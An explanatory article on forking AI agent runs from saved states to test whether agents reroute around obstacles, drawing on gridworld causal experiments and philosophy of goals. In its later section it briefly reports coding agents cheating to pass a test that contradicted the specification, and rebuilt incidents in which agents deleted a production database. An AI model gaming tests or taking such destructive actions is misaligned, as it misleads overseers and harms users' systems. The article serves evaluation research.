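# Forking AI agent runs from saved states to test whether the agent finds another way to the same end

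## What it means to fork an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program connects to tools, so that the model's output can run commands, write files and send messages. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first instruction until it stops. Forking a run means going back to a saved point partway through it and starting one or more new continuations from there. Engineers fork runs to debug and train agents. Researchers can also fork runs to test how an agent responds to obstacles. They block a route, undo finished work or alter the record of earlier steps, then check whether the agent reroutes, meaning that it still reaches the same end by other steps. Some people take rerouting as evidence that the agent has a goal, while others attribute it to trained persistence, instruction-following or the way the test was built.

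### The agent loop and the two halves of a saved run

The surrounding program, usually called the scaffold or harness, works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the request and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again.

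At each step, Codex re-sends the full history, which consists of the instructions, the model's earlier outputs and the tool results. It asks OpenAI's server to store nothing between steps, so the model has only this history to work from. This half of the run's state is easy to save because the history is a file. When the history grows too long, however, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. One of these items is encrypted, so a researcher can store it and send it back but cannot read it.

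The other half is the environment state, which is everything outside the model that affects what happens next: files, databases, running processes, random-number streams, and remote services. Tool calls can change this state. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code on the user's machine, not the closing message.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, write the loop as three equations. With $c_t$ for the history at step $t$ and $s_t$ for the environment state,

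$$u_t \sim \pi(c_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \mathcal{T}(s_t, u_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The model $\pi$ picks an action $u_t$. The environment turns the old state $s_t$ and the action into a new state and a tool result $o_{t+1}$, and the scaffold adds the action and the result to the history. The model's choice does not depend directly on $s_t$, because the model has access to the environment only through tool results, which may be old or wrong. A saved point is therefore a pair, $d_t = (c_t, s_t)$, where $c_t$ is the history and $s_t$ is the state of the environment.

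The two halves often disagree. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,350 runs on a benchmark in which agents fill in a grid by querying tools. Agents declared the task done in 1,074 runs. In 393 of those, the environment held a wrong value that a tool result had confirmed as set.

The same researchers also restored saved states on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and varied the history and the database separately. After a database write, they left either a success or a failure message in the history, and made the write either present or absent in the database. When the write was absent, the agent completed 28% of tasks with the success message and 45% with the failure message. When the write was present, it completed 49% with the success message and 38% with the failure message. So a save that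 pairs a history with the wrong environment state doesn't return the agent to the situation it was in.

Leaving out the history altogether also affects how the new run proceeds. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents, saved a copy of the project's files and had a successor agent continue from it. Some successors received only the files and the original task, while others also received the first agent's full log. The log cut the median number of actions and tool results by 57 to 59%, depending on the successor model. Successors without it spent their effort working out what the first agent had changed and tested.

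### One fork, from save to score

A fork begins with a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment state at one step, stored with the history up to that step. The researcher then loads a fresh copy for each new continuation. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares loading a snapshot with two other ways of returning to a mid-run state. One is prefix re-execution, which reruns the recorded commands from the start. The other is undoing the steps one by one, which fails for actions that can't be reversed, such as many network requests. The paper argues that a snapshot has to contain at least files and memory, and the common kinds of snapshot differ in how much of these they keep.

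*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines how closely a restored state must match the original. A sandbox is forkable at horizon $h$ if any fixed sequence of $h$ actions has the same distribution of trajectories from both states. This is stricter than requiring the files to match, because it also rules out hidden differences that would change the results of the next $h$ actions.

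The researcher then changes one thing, in the environment state or in the history, and hands control back to the same model in the same scaffold with working tools. Everything after that runs live. According to LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, steps before the saved point do not run again because their results are already stored. Later steps, including model calls and outside requests, do run again and may give different results. The original run stays intact alongside the new branch.

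Since later steps may come out differently each time, one continuation per change is weak evidence of the change's effect. Researchers therefore collect several continuations that share the same change, called an arm. One arm, the unchanged fork, should have no change and serves as a placebo. It reveals disturbances caused by restoring the saved state, which is why Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, ask for a comparison between the live run and a restored run with an unedited history. It also shows how often the agent leaves its original route without any change.

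If runs were fully deterministic, the unchanged fork would simply repeat the original. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator in which two branches stay identical to the last bit until the researcher disturbs one of them, so a single pair isolates the effect of the disturbance. This is rarely possible with agents that run on hosted language models. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that a fork alone does not prove causation, and that researchers still have to report their repeats, their controls and anything else that might differ between arms.

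The last step is scoring, which should be based on the final state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may tell the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A test for rerouting also needs the action log to show whether the agent reached the same end by a different route.

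Li and colleagues carry out nearly the whole procedure, but for training. They pick up to four decision points in a coding agent's run, restore each state, make the model take a different action, let it continue, and score the result by whether it passes hidden tests. They estimate the value of the original decision as the difference between the original score and the new one. Because they change the agent's action and leave the environment alone, their forks measure the value of a choice, not whether an agent gets round an obstacle. Zhuang and colleagues also restore saved states, but add a summary of the failed attempt to the restored history. The summary helps an agent finish its task, but in a test for rerouting it would be a second change on top of the obstacle.

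### From one reply to a whole continuation

Some re-runs are less extensive. AgentLens, a research tool that runs Anthropic's Claude Code agent and tracks its file changes in a hidden git repository, offers four re-run methods. Dreadnode's guide to them, *Resampling & Replay*, orders them from least resource-intensive to most thorough.

| Method | What runs again | What the researcher can edit | What it can show |
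|---|---|---|---|
| Turn resample | One model reply, no tools | Nothing | How much the next move varies |
| Intervention | One model reply, no tools | Earlier assistant text, tool results, system prompt | How the next move depends on the history |
| Session resample | A whole session, with tools | Nothing | Different complete routes from the start of a session |
| Turn replay | Everything from a chosen turn onward, with tools | An added prompt only | Different complete routes from mid-run, including a reroute |

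Of the four methods, only turn replay can show a full reroute, in which the agent departs from a half-finished plan and follows another route to an end state. Turn resampling and interventions produce only the model's next move. For example, if an intervention changes a tool result to a download error, the model might request a different download site, but no command has run, and the agent might give up two steps later. Session resampling produces complete routes with end states, but it starts at the beginning of a session, so there is no half-finished plan in that session to depart from.

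To branch at turn $N$, turn replay cuts the transcript just after the model's messages in turn $N-1$. It checks out a separate copy of the working directory from the nearest file snapshot at or before turn $N$, then resends the original tool results from turn $N-1$ to the model. The model writes a new reply and continues with real tools. Several continuations can run side by side, each in its own copy of the files. Dreadnode labels the feature experimental and notes that it cannot undo anything outside the working directory, such as network requests.

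In the table, the method that allows edits to earlier tool results runs no tools, and the method that runs tools allows only an added prompt. A researcher who wants to edit the history and then let the agent continue has to build that combination separately. The model's reasoning can't be edited, because Anthropic's servers check its cryptographic signature and reject any request in which it has changed. (An older copy of AgentLens' *Glossary* gives edited reasoning as an example of an intervention, but the current guide rules this out.) An edited tool result may therefore appear alongside unedited reasoning that discusses the original result.

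### A running example

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to get a small web service to pass an acceptance check, a script that sends the service a few requests and compares the answers with the expected ones. The agent cannot edit the script. By step 40, the agent has written most of the code and created a database, and it is about to install a package from a mirror, a server that hosts copies of software packages. The researcher takes a snapshot here and starts five arms from it.

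| Arm | Environment state | History |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged fork | As saved | As saved |
| Mirror unreachable | A network rule blocks the mirror | As saved |
| Database deleted | The database is gone | As saved |
| History edited | As saved | The tool result for creating the database now reports a failure |
| Mirror unreachable, request withdrawn | A network rule blocks the mirror | A new message from the user withdraws the request |

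In every arm, the researcher runs the acceptance check on the final environment state and reads the log to see which route the agent took. If the mirror is unreachable, the agent might try another mirror, build the package from source, or write the few functions it needs. If the database has been deleted, the history still records it as present, so the agent will learn of the loss only when it looks or when a query fails. In the arm with the edited history, the database exists but the history records it as missing.

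The right comparison for the arm with the withdrawn request is the arm where the mirror is unreachable and the request still stands, because the two differ only in the user's message. The unchanged fork also differs in whether the mirror is reachable.

### Why the fork starts in the middle

Forking the run at step 40 tests something different from blocking the mirror at the outset and starting the agent from scratch, though the latter would be simpler. An agent that meets the block early can plan around it, perhaps with a design that never needs the package, so its route doesn't replace an earlier one. By step 40, the agent has already recorded a plan and built a database to suit it. It can then patch the plan, discard it or stop.

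Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when patching is the better choice. The paper is theoretical, by an author at an investment firm. Let $d$ be the depth of the damage, the share of the remaining $n$ actions that are broken or depend on broken ones. The advantage of repairing the old plan over making a new one is

$$\varphi(d) = [c_P - c_R(d)] - \Delta(d) + \sigma n\,[\delta_P - \delta_R(d)].$$

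The first bracket is the effort a new plan takes minus the effort a repair takes. $\Delta(d)$ is the quality lost by patching. The last term is how many more actions a new plan would change than a repair would, multiplied by a penalty $\sigma$ per change. The penalty is there because people and other programs may already rely on the old plan. Repair is the better choice while $\varphi$ is positive. This comparison doesn't apply to an agent starting fresh, because it has no old plan to repair.

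How much of a plan the agent must recheck depends on how its actions are linked. If ten remaining actions form a single chain and one breaks at random, the agent must recheck 5.5 on average, including the broken one. If they form two separate chains of five, the average is 3. When disruptions keep coming and every revision carries a penalty, the best policy can be to continue with a plan the agent "would never choose fresh". Two agents that face the same blocked mirror, one at step 1 and one at step 40, could therefore take different routes and both be acting sensibly. Tewari traces the penalty for changing plans to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as commitments.

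Some language models act differently when their history already contains work. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) wrote ten made-up steps of fruitless searching into an agent's history, rather than restoring a saved run, and then let the agent search a fixed set of documents with live tools. With no history, the model Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search every time. It switched 87% of the time after a neutral history of the same length, and 23.5% of the time after the fruitless one. For the eight other models compared, the fruitless history lowered switching by 0 to 17.4 percentage points relative to the neutral one.

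This effect is too uneven to assume in an untested model. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), written scenarios about money already spent shifted the choices of the model gpt-oss-120B by less than 2 points, compared with roughly 35 for people. But those scenarios described a past investment in a sentence and did not involve an agent's run.

The work an agent has already done in a run also changes how likely it is to finish. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a computer-use agent had failed and let it try again, either from a full reset or from a point partway through the failed run, rebuilt by prefix re-execution. Every choice of mid-run starting point beat the full reset, though the gap shrank as the agent was given more retries. So for the web service, the success rate of agents starting from scratch can't replace that of the unchanged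 fork at step 40, even when the mirror works.

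## The case that rerouting reveals a goal

The argument that rerouting reveals a goal is older than computing, and people usually trace it to the psychologist William James. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), James asked how to tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one. His answer was to put an obstacle in the way and see what happens.

### A fixed end and varying means

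Iron filings near a magnet fly straight to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never pass round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. His end stays fixed while his path changes as much as it needs to, whereas the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it reaches the magnet.

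James's other example compares air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles that rise into an upturned jar of water stay lodged at the top, although dipping back towards the rim would free them. A frog in the same place searches about, then swims down and out under the rim, even though it has to move away from the air before it can reach it. The frog and the bubbles behave alike until they meet the jar, so watching them rise through open water wouldn't reveal the difference.

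From these cases James concludes that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them are "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". A one-line definition of intelligence is also often attributed to him. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) prints it as a quotation: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". That sentence is not in James's chapter. It fairly paraphrases his contrast between Romeo and the filings, but it defines intelligence, whereas James gives a test for the presence of mind. It also omits his condition that the idea of the end must help determine what the agent does.

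Physiologists had already run a version of the test on headless frogs. When they put acid on a frog's right knee, its right foot wiped the acid off. If they then amputated that foot, the left foot would often wipe the acid off instead. Pflüger and Lewes, whose reasoning James reports, argued that a mere trigger could not produce this. If irritated skin simply set off the right leg, the frog would wave its stump, as sometimes happened, and its left leg would stay still.

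James does not say whether this argument succeeds, and the book's next chapter contains a reason to doubt it. Shutting an eyelid against a cinder serves a person as well as running for a train does, but it is a reflex. An outside observer could not tell the two apart by how well they fit their purpose. The headless frog's movements are also so regular that James compares them to a jumping-jack's. The spinal cord might contain a second reflex that takes over when the first one fails, so one successful reroute is weaker evidence of a goal than the story of Romeo suggests.

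### Persistence, plasticity and the ball in the bowl

Later writers tried to describe goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds, using the terms equifinality, plasticity and persistence. Equifinality means that many starting conditions lead to the same final state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out the philosopher Ernest Nagel's definitions of the other two. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal state by alternative paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to events that threaten to keep it from the goal state. In the web-service example, an agent that loses its package mirror at step 40, builds the package from source and passes the acceptance check has shown both plasticity and persistence.

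McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, defines the same words a little differently. Persistence is the tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity is the ability to find that trajectory from many starting points. A homing torpedo has both. An agent that keeps retrying the blocked mirror until the mirror comes back would be persistent in McShea's sense, but it would not have rerouted.

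Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, explains all of these features with the attractor, an idea from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* defines an attractor as a region of a system's possible states that the system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller such region. Its basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system ends up there. Heylighen proposes that a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium, which means roughly one that takes a continuing supply of energy to maintain. The system then compensates automatically for any disturbance that leaves it inside the same basin. This explanation doesn't require conscious intention or that the future act on the present.

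We can think of each arm of a forked run as placing the agent at a different point in this space to see whether it still ends in the same region. A failed reroute doesn't show that the agent had no goal, because a large enough obstacle may have pushed the agent out of the basin.

The standard objection to such accounts is that a ball in a bowl is equifinal, persistent and plastic, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, and rolls back if someone nudges it. Heylighen excludes the ball by requiring that the attractor be far from equilibrium. *Goal-directedness*, by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, distinguishes the ball, which returns without effort, from a goal-directed system, which must intervene to reach a state that would not otherwise be stable. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*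 (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) compares a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows it with a boat that can zigzag against the wind.

Other researchers disagree about whether the ball is goal-directed. McShea accepts that it is, very slightly, and treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Bedau thinks no condition of this type can succeed, and goes through the attempts to repair Nagel's definition. One attempt requires the system to depend on at least two independent variables, but a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature meets that condition and has no goal. Another requires two independent restoring forces, but a steel pendulum above a magnet is subject to both gravity and magnetism and has no goal either. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep mammalian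 blood at about 90% water, which ought to count. Bedau attributes these failures to defining goals in purely descriptive terms, without reference to value.

A researcher who forks agent runs can make some progress without settling this, because James's obstacles are harder to get past than a nudge. If the ball rolls into a cup-shaped fence halfway down the bowl, it stays there, because it would have to go uphill to get out. The bubbles in the jar are stuck because they would have to go down before they could rise. An obstacle rules out such systems when getting around it requires first moving away from the end. Building a package from source is such a step, because for a while it brings the web service no closer to passing its check.

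But even very simple systems can take detours. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied moving patterns in Lenia, a simulated grid in which every cell follows the same fixed rule. They placed patches on the grid that gave a pattern no information. Three of the four patterns they tested tended to steer away from these patches, although nobody had designed them to and they had no representation of danger. They turned as a side effect of recovering their shape. Lenia has no obvious energy variable, yet its patterns meet many of the classic criteria, which Cool and colleagues take as a reason to drop Heylighen's energy requirement. They also found that the patterns recovered their shape but not their heading, which they call partial equifinality. So whether a system returns to "the same" end depends on which features count as the end, and a researcher has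 to choose those features before running the forks.

### A gridworld that can run backwards

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind turned the old test into a procedure for AI. They ran six small experiments in gridworlds, flat grids of tiles where an agent moves one step at a time. The agents were neural networks they had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good outcomes. They treated each agent as a black box and used only its behaviour as evidence.

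Their description of a run has four parts. At each step $t$ there is a world state $w_t$, an observation $o_t$ that the agent receives, the agent's memory $m_t$ and its action $a_t$. Each of these can involve chance. The team rewrites them so that all the chance comes from a single random seed, $\omega$:

$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega), \qquad o_t = O(w_t, \omega),$$
$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega), \qquad a_t = A(m_t, \omega).$$

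The value of $\omega$ determines everything else. This is less artificial than it looks, because computer programs usually calculate their "random" numbers from a seed.

The simulator records a run as a trace, a list with one entry per step. The entry for step $t$ holds the seed $\omega$, the state $s_t$ (the world state and the agent's memory), and the pair $x_t$ (the observation and the action). Since the process is deterministic, the simulator can rewind the trace to any step and replay it from there with the same result.

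We can intervene on the trace in two basic ways. Replacing $\omega$ with a new seed at the first step gives a new trajectory, another sample of how the agent behaves in that sort of world. Keeping $\omega$ and replacing $s_2$ with an altered state $s_2'$ gives a fork, a new branch that shares its first step with the original and can differ from there on. The change can be to the world or to the agent's memory, since $s_t$ contains both. Because the seed stays the same, any difference between the fork and the original must come from the change.

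A single branch covers only one seed, so the researcher runs many continuations from the altered state. Some changes, such as a lava tile suddenly appearing next to the agent, would never happen in the system by themselves. Déletang and colleagues point out that earlier runs can't replace the new ones in these cases, because no earlier run contains the altered situation.

### Why watching is not enough

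The method depends on a distinction between observing and intervening. $P(X \mid Y=y)$ is the probability of $X$ among runs in which $Y$ happened to equal $y$. $P(X \mid do(Y=y))$ is the probability of $X$ when the researcher sets $Y$ to $y$, so that $Y$ no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. The two probabilities can differ widely when a third factor affects both $X$ and $Y$.

Déletang and colleagues show this with a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lies at the left or right end of the crossbar, and the run finishes when the agent reaches either end. The floor is grass or sand, and in the standard mazes each floor type always goes with the same pill position. They trained agent A only on these standard mazes, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

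The experimenters put the agent at the start of one of the standard mazes and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end. They made this change before the agent set off, so the experiment did not restore a saved state or interrupt a run. In a separate test, they set the type of floor. The probabilities below are estimates from 1,000 runs.

| What the researcher does | Agent's choice | Agent A | Agent B |
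|---|---|---|---|
| Observes the pill on the left | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Observes the pill on the right | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Puts the pill on the left | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Puts the pill on the right | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Makes the floor grass | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Makes the floor sand | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The paper's text pairs sand with the left side, while its table of results pairs grass with the left. The conclusion is the same either way.)

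Under observation, both agents seem to go for the pill. When the researchers place the pill themselves, agent A finds it about half the time. This doesn't mean that agent A half-follows the pill. Let $q_g$ and $q_s$ be the probabilities that the agent goes left on grass and on sand when the pill is on the left. If the researchers put the pill on the left, the probability that the agent goes left is

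$$q_g\,P(\text{grass}) + q_s\,P(\text{sand}).$$

The observed probability is also a weighted average of $q_g$ and $q_s$, but its weights are the shares of grass and sand among mazes that happen to have the pill on the left. In the standard mazes, the floor that goes with a left-hand pill has a weight of 1 and the other floor has a weight of 0. When the researchers place the pill themselves, each floor has a weight of one half. Agent A followed the floor and ignored the pill, so it went left on one floor and right on the other, which gives a score of $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12$.

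A record of completed tasks has the same weakness. If an agent has passed a thousand acceptance checks, we can't tell from this whether it was responding to the checks or to something that always came with them.

### A push partway through

The T-maze test changed the starting position, while another of the team's experiments disturbs a run already under way, which is closer to blocking a mirror at step 40. In this maze, a grass or sand tile at the start indicates which end has the reward. The agent can see only one tile in each direction, so the cue is out of sight by the time it reaches the junction. The experiment used one agent with an internal memory and one without.

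Both agents did well when the team didn't intervene. The agent with memory reached the correct end with probability 0.996 for either cue, and the agent without memory did so with probability 0.990 for one cue and 0.977 for the other. The agent without memory apparently walked along the wall on the side of the reward, so its position in the corridor kept track of which end was correct.

The team then let each agent see the cue and set off, and in half of the runs pushed it to the opposite wall before it reached the junction. They did this during live runs. The simulator could have rewound a saved trace and branched from it, but this wasn't necessary for the experiment. After the push, the agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The agent without memory nearly always went to the wrong end, reaching the correct one with probability 0.107 for one cue and 0.004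 for the other.

Like James's frog, the agent with memory reached the same end from a place it would never have chosen to be in. The other agent's failure is less informative about goals, because the push removed its only record of where the reward was. Even an agent that cared only about the reward would have gone wrong. Similarly, if a researcher deleted the file in which a coding agent kept its plan and the agent then stopped, it might have stopped because it had lost the goal or only because it had lost its notes.

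Another of the six experiments shows that an agent can get past an obstacle without responding to it. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key opens the door. Two agents both collected the reward almost every time. When the researchers closed the door, both picked up the key with probability 0.998. When they opened it, one agent's probability fell to 0.513, while the other's was still 0.996. The second agent gets through a closed door because it almost always takes the key, even when the door is open. Without the open-door runs, which serve as the unchanged fork, its behaviour would look like a sensible reaction to the obstacle.

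### What a successful reroute rules out

The inference from a reroute to a goal works by comparing predictions. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the agent chooses its steps because they lead to a certain end, and let $H$ be some rival. If $r$ stands for a successful reroute, then

$$\frac{P(G \mid r)}{P(H \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid G)}{P(r \mid H)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(H)}.$$

A reroute counts against $H$ to the extent that $H$ made it unlikely. Déletang and colleagues make this kind of calculation for two agents, one red and one blue, that step left or right together, with one leading and the other copying. Watching them leaves the probability that blue is the leader at 0.5, however they move. If the researchers force red to go left and blue goes right, the probability rises to 0.823. If blue also goes left, it falls only to 0.361, because a blue leader would have gone left half the time anyway.

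Several explanations that don't involve a goal make a successful reroute very unlikely. One is that the agent is repeating a memorised sequence of steps, as the filings repeat their path. If that sequence includes the blocked mirror, the agent will stop there. Another is that the agent is responding to a cue that normally accompanies the end, as agent A did with the floor. A reroute rules this out if the obstacle separates the cue from the end. A third is that the half-finished work was prompting the agent to continue, as the wall did for the agent without memory. Undoing the work tests for this. If the agent also takes the new route much less often in the unchanged fork, it was not simply going to take that route anyway.

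A single reroute cannot rule out that the agent has a ready-made response to that particular obstacle, like a second reflex in the frog's spinal cord. The agent might have learned only the habit "if one mirror fails, try another." An agent with only that habit would be certain to reroute around a blocked mirror, so the reroute is no evidence against this explanation. Blocking a hundred more mirrors would not provide such evidence either, only a more exact estimate of how reliable the habit is.

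In an experiment on generalisation, Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to collect a reward in a square room. The first trained with rewards all over the room, and the second with rewards only in the southern quarter. With the reward in the south, the second agent collected it with probability 0.986, about the same as the first. When the researchers moved the reward before the run started, the second agent's probability of success fell to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. The first agent's stayed between 0.985 and 0.988 everywhere. More tests in the south would not have revealed this difference.

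The case for a goal is strongest when the agent gets around many different obstacles. For the web service, it is therefore better to block the mirror in some continuations, delete the database in others and fill the disk in others than to block the mirror every time. If the agent passes the acceptance check in all of them, explaining its behaviour by habits requires a separate habit for each obstacle. With enough obstacles, especially ones the agent is unlikely to have met in training, that list of habits becomes longer and less plausible than the explanation that the agent does what will get the check to pass.

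Rerouting reveals a goal only in the modest sense that the end controls the choice of steps. It doesn't show that the agent represents the end in advance, or that the end is the agent's own. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes how a system can compensate for disturbances without anticipating anything, and distinguishes a target that a designer assigns to a machine from a goal that a living system generates by maintaining itself. A thermostat's target belongs to its designers, yet it explains what the heating does when someone opens a window. People who attribute an agent's reroutes to trained persistence or to following instructions can accept the modest sense and still deny that the agent has a goal of its own.

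### From gridworlds to language models

Déletang and colleagues expected their method to apply to language models. They name GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, as a system whose observations and actions are both text. The difference between observing and intervening holds for any system, and so does the argument for varied obstacles. Language-model agents are easier to study in one respect, because much of what they remember is in their history, where a researcher can read and edit it, while a gridworld agent's memory is a list of numbers inside a network.

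Researchers mostly can't control chance in hosted models as the gridworld team could, so they can't rely on a single pair of continuations. The gridworld team could also run 1,000 continuations for each question because each took little compute. Even so, they gave no confidence intervals, which they list as a limitation.

The team had also trained the gridworld agents themselves, so they could confirm that the method gave the right answer about each one. The gridworlds were simple enough for them to know what to test. The room had four quarters, and a test in each covered it. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a software task can go wrong, or of the obstacles included in a large language model's training, so it is hard to tell whether an obstacle is new to the agent. Déletang and colleagues call finding the right hypotheses and experiments the main challenge of their method. It takes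 ingenuity and a lot of labour, and they did not know how to automate it.

It is also less clear what the agent is. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what the observer defines as the agent. In a gridworld the agent is the network, but a language-model agent is a model inside a scaffold. If the scaffold switches to a second mirror after a failed download, the reroute is evidence about the two together and little evidence about the model alone.

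Sometimes a fork is impossible because the agent acts in the real world or its owner restricts access to it. Déletang and colleagues tested a substitute. They watched an unknown agent pick up a red pill in one room and asked what it would have done if the gate to a different room had been open. To answer without rewinding the agent, they trained one agent to seek red pills and another to seek green ones, and used the pair to model what the unknown agent might be. The model gave a probability of 0.992 that the unknown agent would have taken the red pill again. This figure depends on the unknown agent being similar to the two reference agents, and the team acknowledges that nobody can check such an answer by experiment.

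## The case that rerouting has other explanations

When the package mirror fails and the agent builds the package from source instead, its goal may be to get a passing check. It may also be following the request for one that is still in its history, or persisting because training rewarded it for not giving up. All three explanations predict the reroute, so a researcher has to find forks on which they predict different results.

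### Rivals and the forks that test them

The simplest alternative explanation for rerouting is that the model is obeying the user. The scaffold re-sends the user's request at every step, so a model that follows its prompt will keep working towards the acceptance check as long as the request remains. In the forked arm that tests this explanation, the mirror is unreachable and the user withdraws the request.

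One sentence of instruction can change whether an agent cheats. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents had to follow a specification and were told that their work would be accepted when all tests passed, but one test contradicted the specification. Five models cheated to pass the tests, in 88% of runs overall. When the models were told which requirement came first, they cheated in none of 280 runs. In 279 of those runs, the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The comparison was between whole runs under different instructions, not forks from a saved state.

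Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, came closer to a fork. They rebuilt reported accidents offline, such as a coding agent's deletion of a company's production database, and collected 208 runs in which current models repeated the harm. They cut each run at the first harmful step and had the same model make that choice again, five times with the history unchanged and five times with each of several single edits. In 63 runs, removing the task's request for the step or the pressure to take it at least halved the harm rate, while a neutral note of the same length did not. They repeated only that one choice, so they tested the agent's next move and not where it would have ended up.

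A second possible explanation for rerouting is that training has rewarded persistence. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks typically rewards a run if its final result passes the tests, so it can strengthen any tendency to keep trying. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents trade off honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, attributes some recently reported agent behaviour to such training on coding and security tasks. It suggests this as one reason its own agents, which negotiated with colleagues over Slack instead, misbehaved less, but it did not test that suggestion.

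Showing that the agent's persistence came from training wouldn't rule out a goal, because training could also have given it one. Trained persistence applies to obstacles in general, whereas an agent with a goal has reason to get around only the obstacles that block its end. To tell them apart, the researcher can block a step that no longer serves the end, such as downloading a package that the code has stopped using. An agent guided by the acceptance check should leave the download alone, but a merely persistent one may work hard to get around the block.

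The rerouting may also come from the scaffold rather than the model. A researcher can test for this by restoring the same state with automatic retries turned off, or by putting the same model in a different scaffold. Wang and colleagues tested two models on ten of their rebuilt accidents in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The models caused harm about as often as they did in the researchers' own scaffold. That comparison covers only harmful actions, so the scaffold could still affect how an agent recovers from a failed download.

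The agent may also reroute because its history resembles text it was trained on. Language models learn from text in which engineers get past failed downloads, so a model given a similar history may continue it the same way. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call this the extrapolation explanation. They propose describing an experiment to models from other developers and asking them to predict the result. If the predictions are right, the experiment can't distinguish an inner state from a continuation of familiar text, although the state may still exist.

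In one study, GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading stories of trauma and less anxious after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. They could probably also predict that an agent would reroute around a blocked download mirror, since most people who have read about programming would expect the programmer to look for another source. A more informative fork keeps the request, the obstacle and the files the same, and rewrites the history in another style. If the agent then reroutes much less often, the style of the history was part of the cause.

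### Outcome devaluation

The remaining alternative explanation is habit, in which a cue triggers a response regardless of the outcome's current value. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from a goal, a habit or both, so behaviour alone rarely shows which produced it. Psychologists distinguish the two using outcome devaluation, as Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did with rats in an influential 1981 study.

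The animal first learns an action that earns food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes another method, pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. In the test, the animal can perform the action again but gets no food. If the action still produced the less attractive food, the animal could learn during the test that the action was no longer worthwhile, and even a habit would fade.

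An animal acting for the food should stop, but one acting from habit should carry on, as extensively trained animals often do. Long training produces habits less reliably in people. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy volunteers this way.

Stopping doesn't prove that an animal plans, however. Suppose it has learned how often it can expect to visit each later state $s'$ from its present state $s$, written $M(s,s')$, and separately how much each state is worth, $R(s')$. It can then value its present state as

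$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

The stored table $M$ is called the successor representation. Devaluing the food changes the rewards, $R$, so the animal's behaviour can change at once without planning. If a familiar passage is blocked, though, $M$ is out of date and the animal has to relearn it. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that the early devaluation studies in effect changed only the rewards, so they couldn't distinguish such an animal from one that plans. Tests with forked runs need both kinds of change for the same reason. Blocking the mirror changes which states the agent can reach, and removing the reason for the check changes what the final state is worth.

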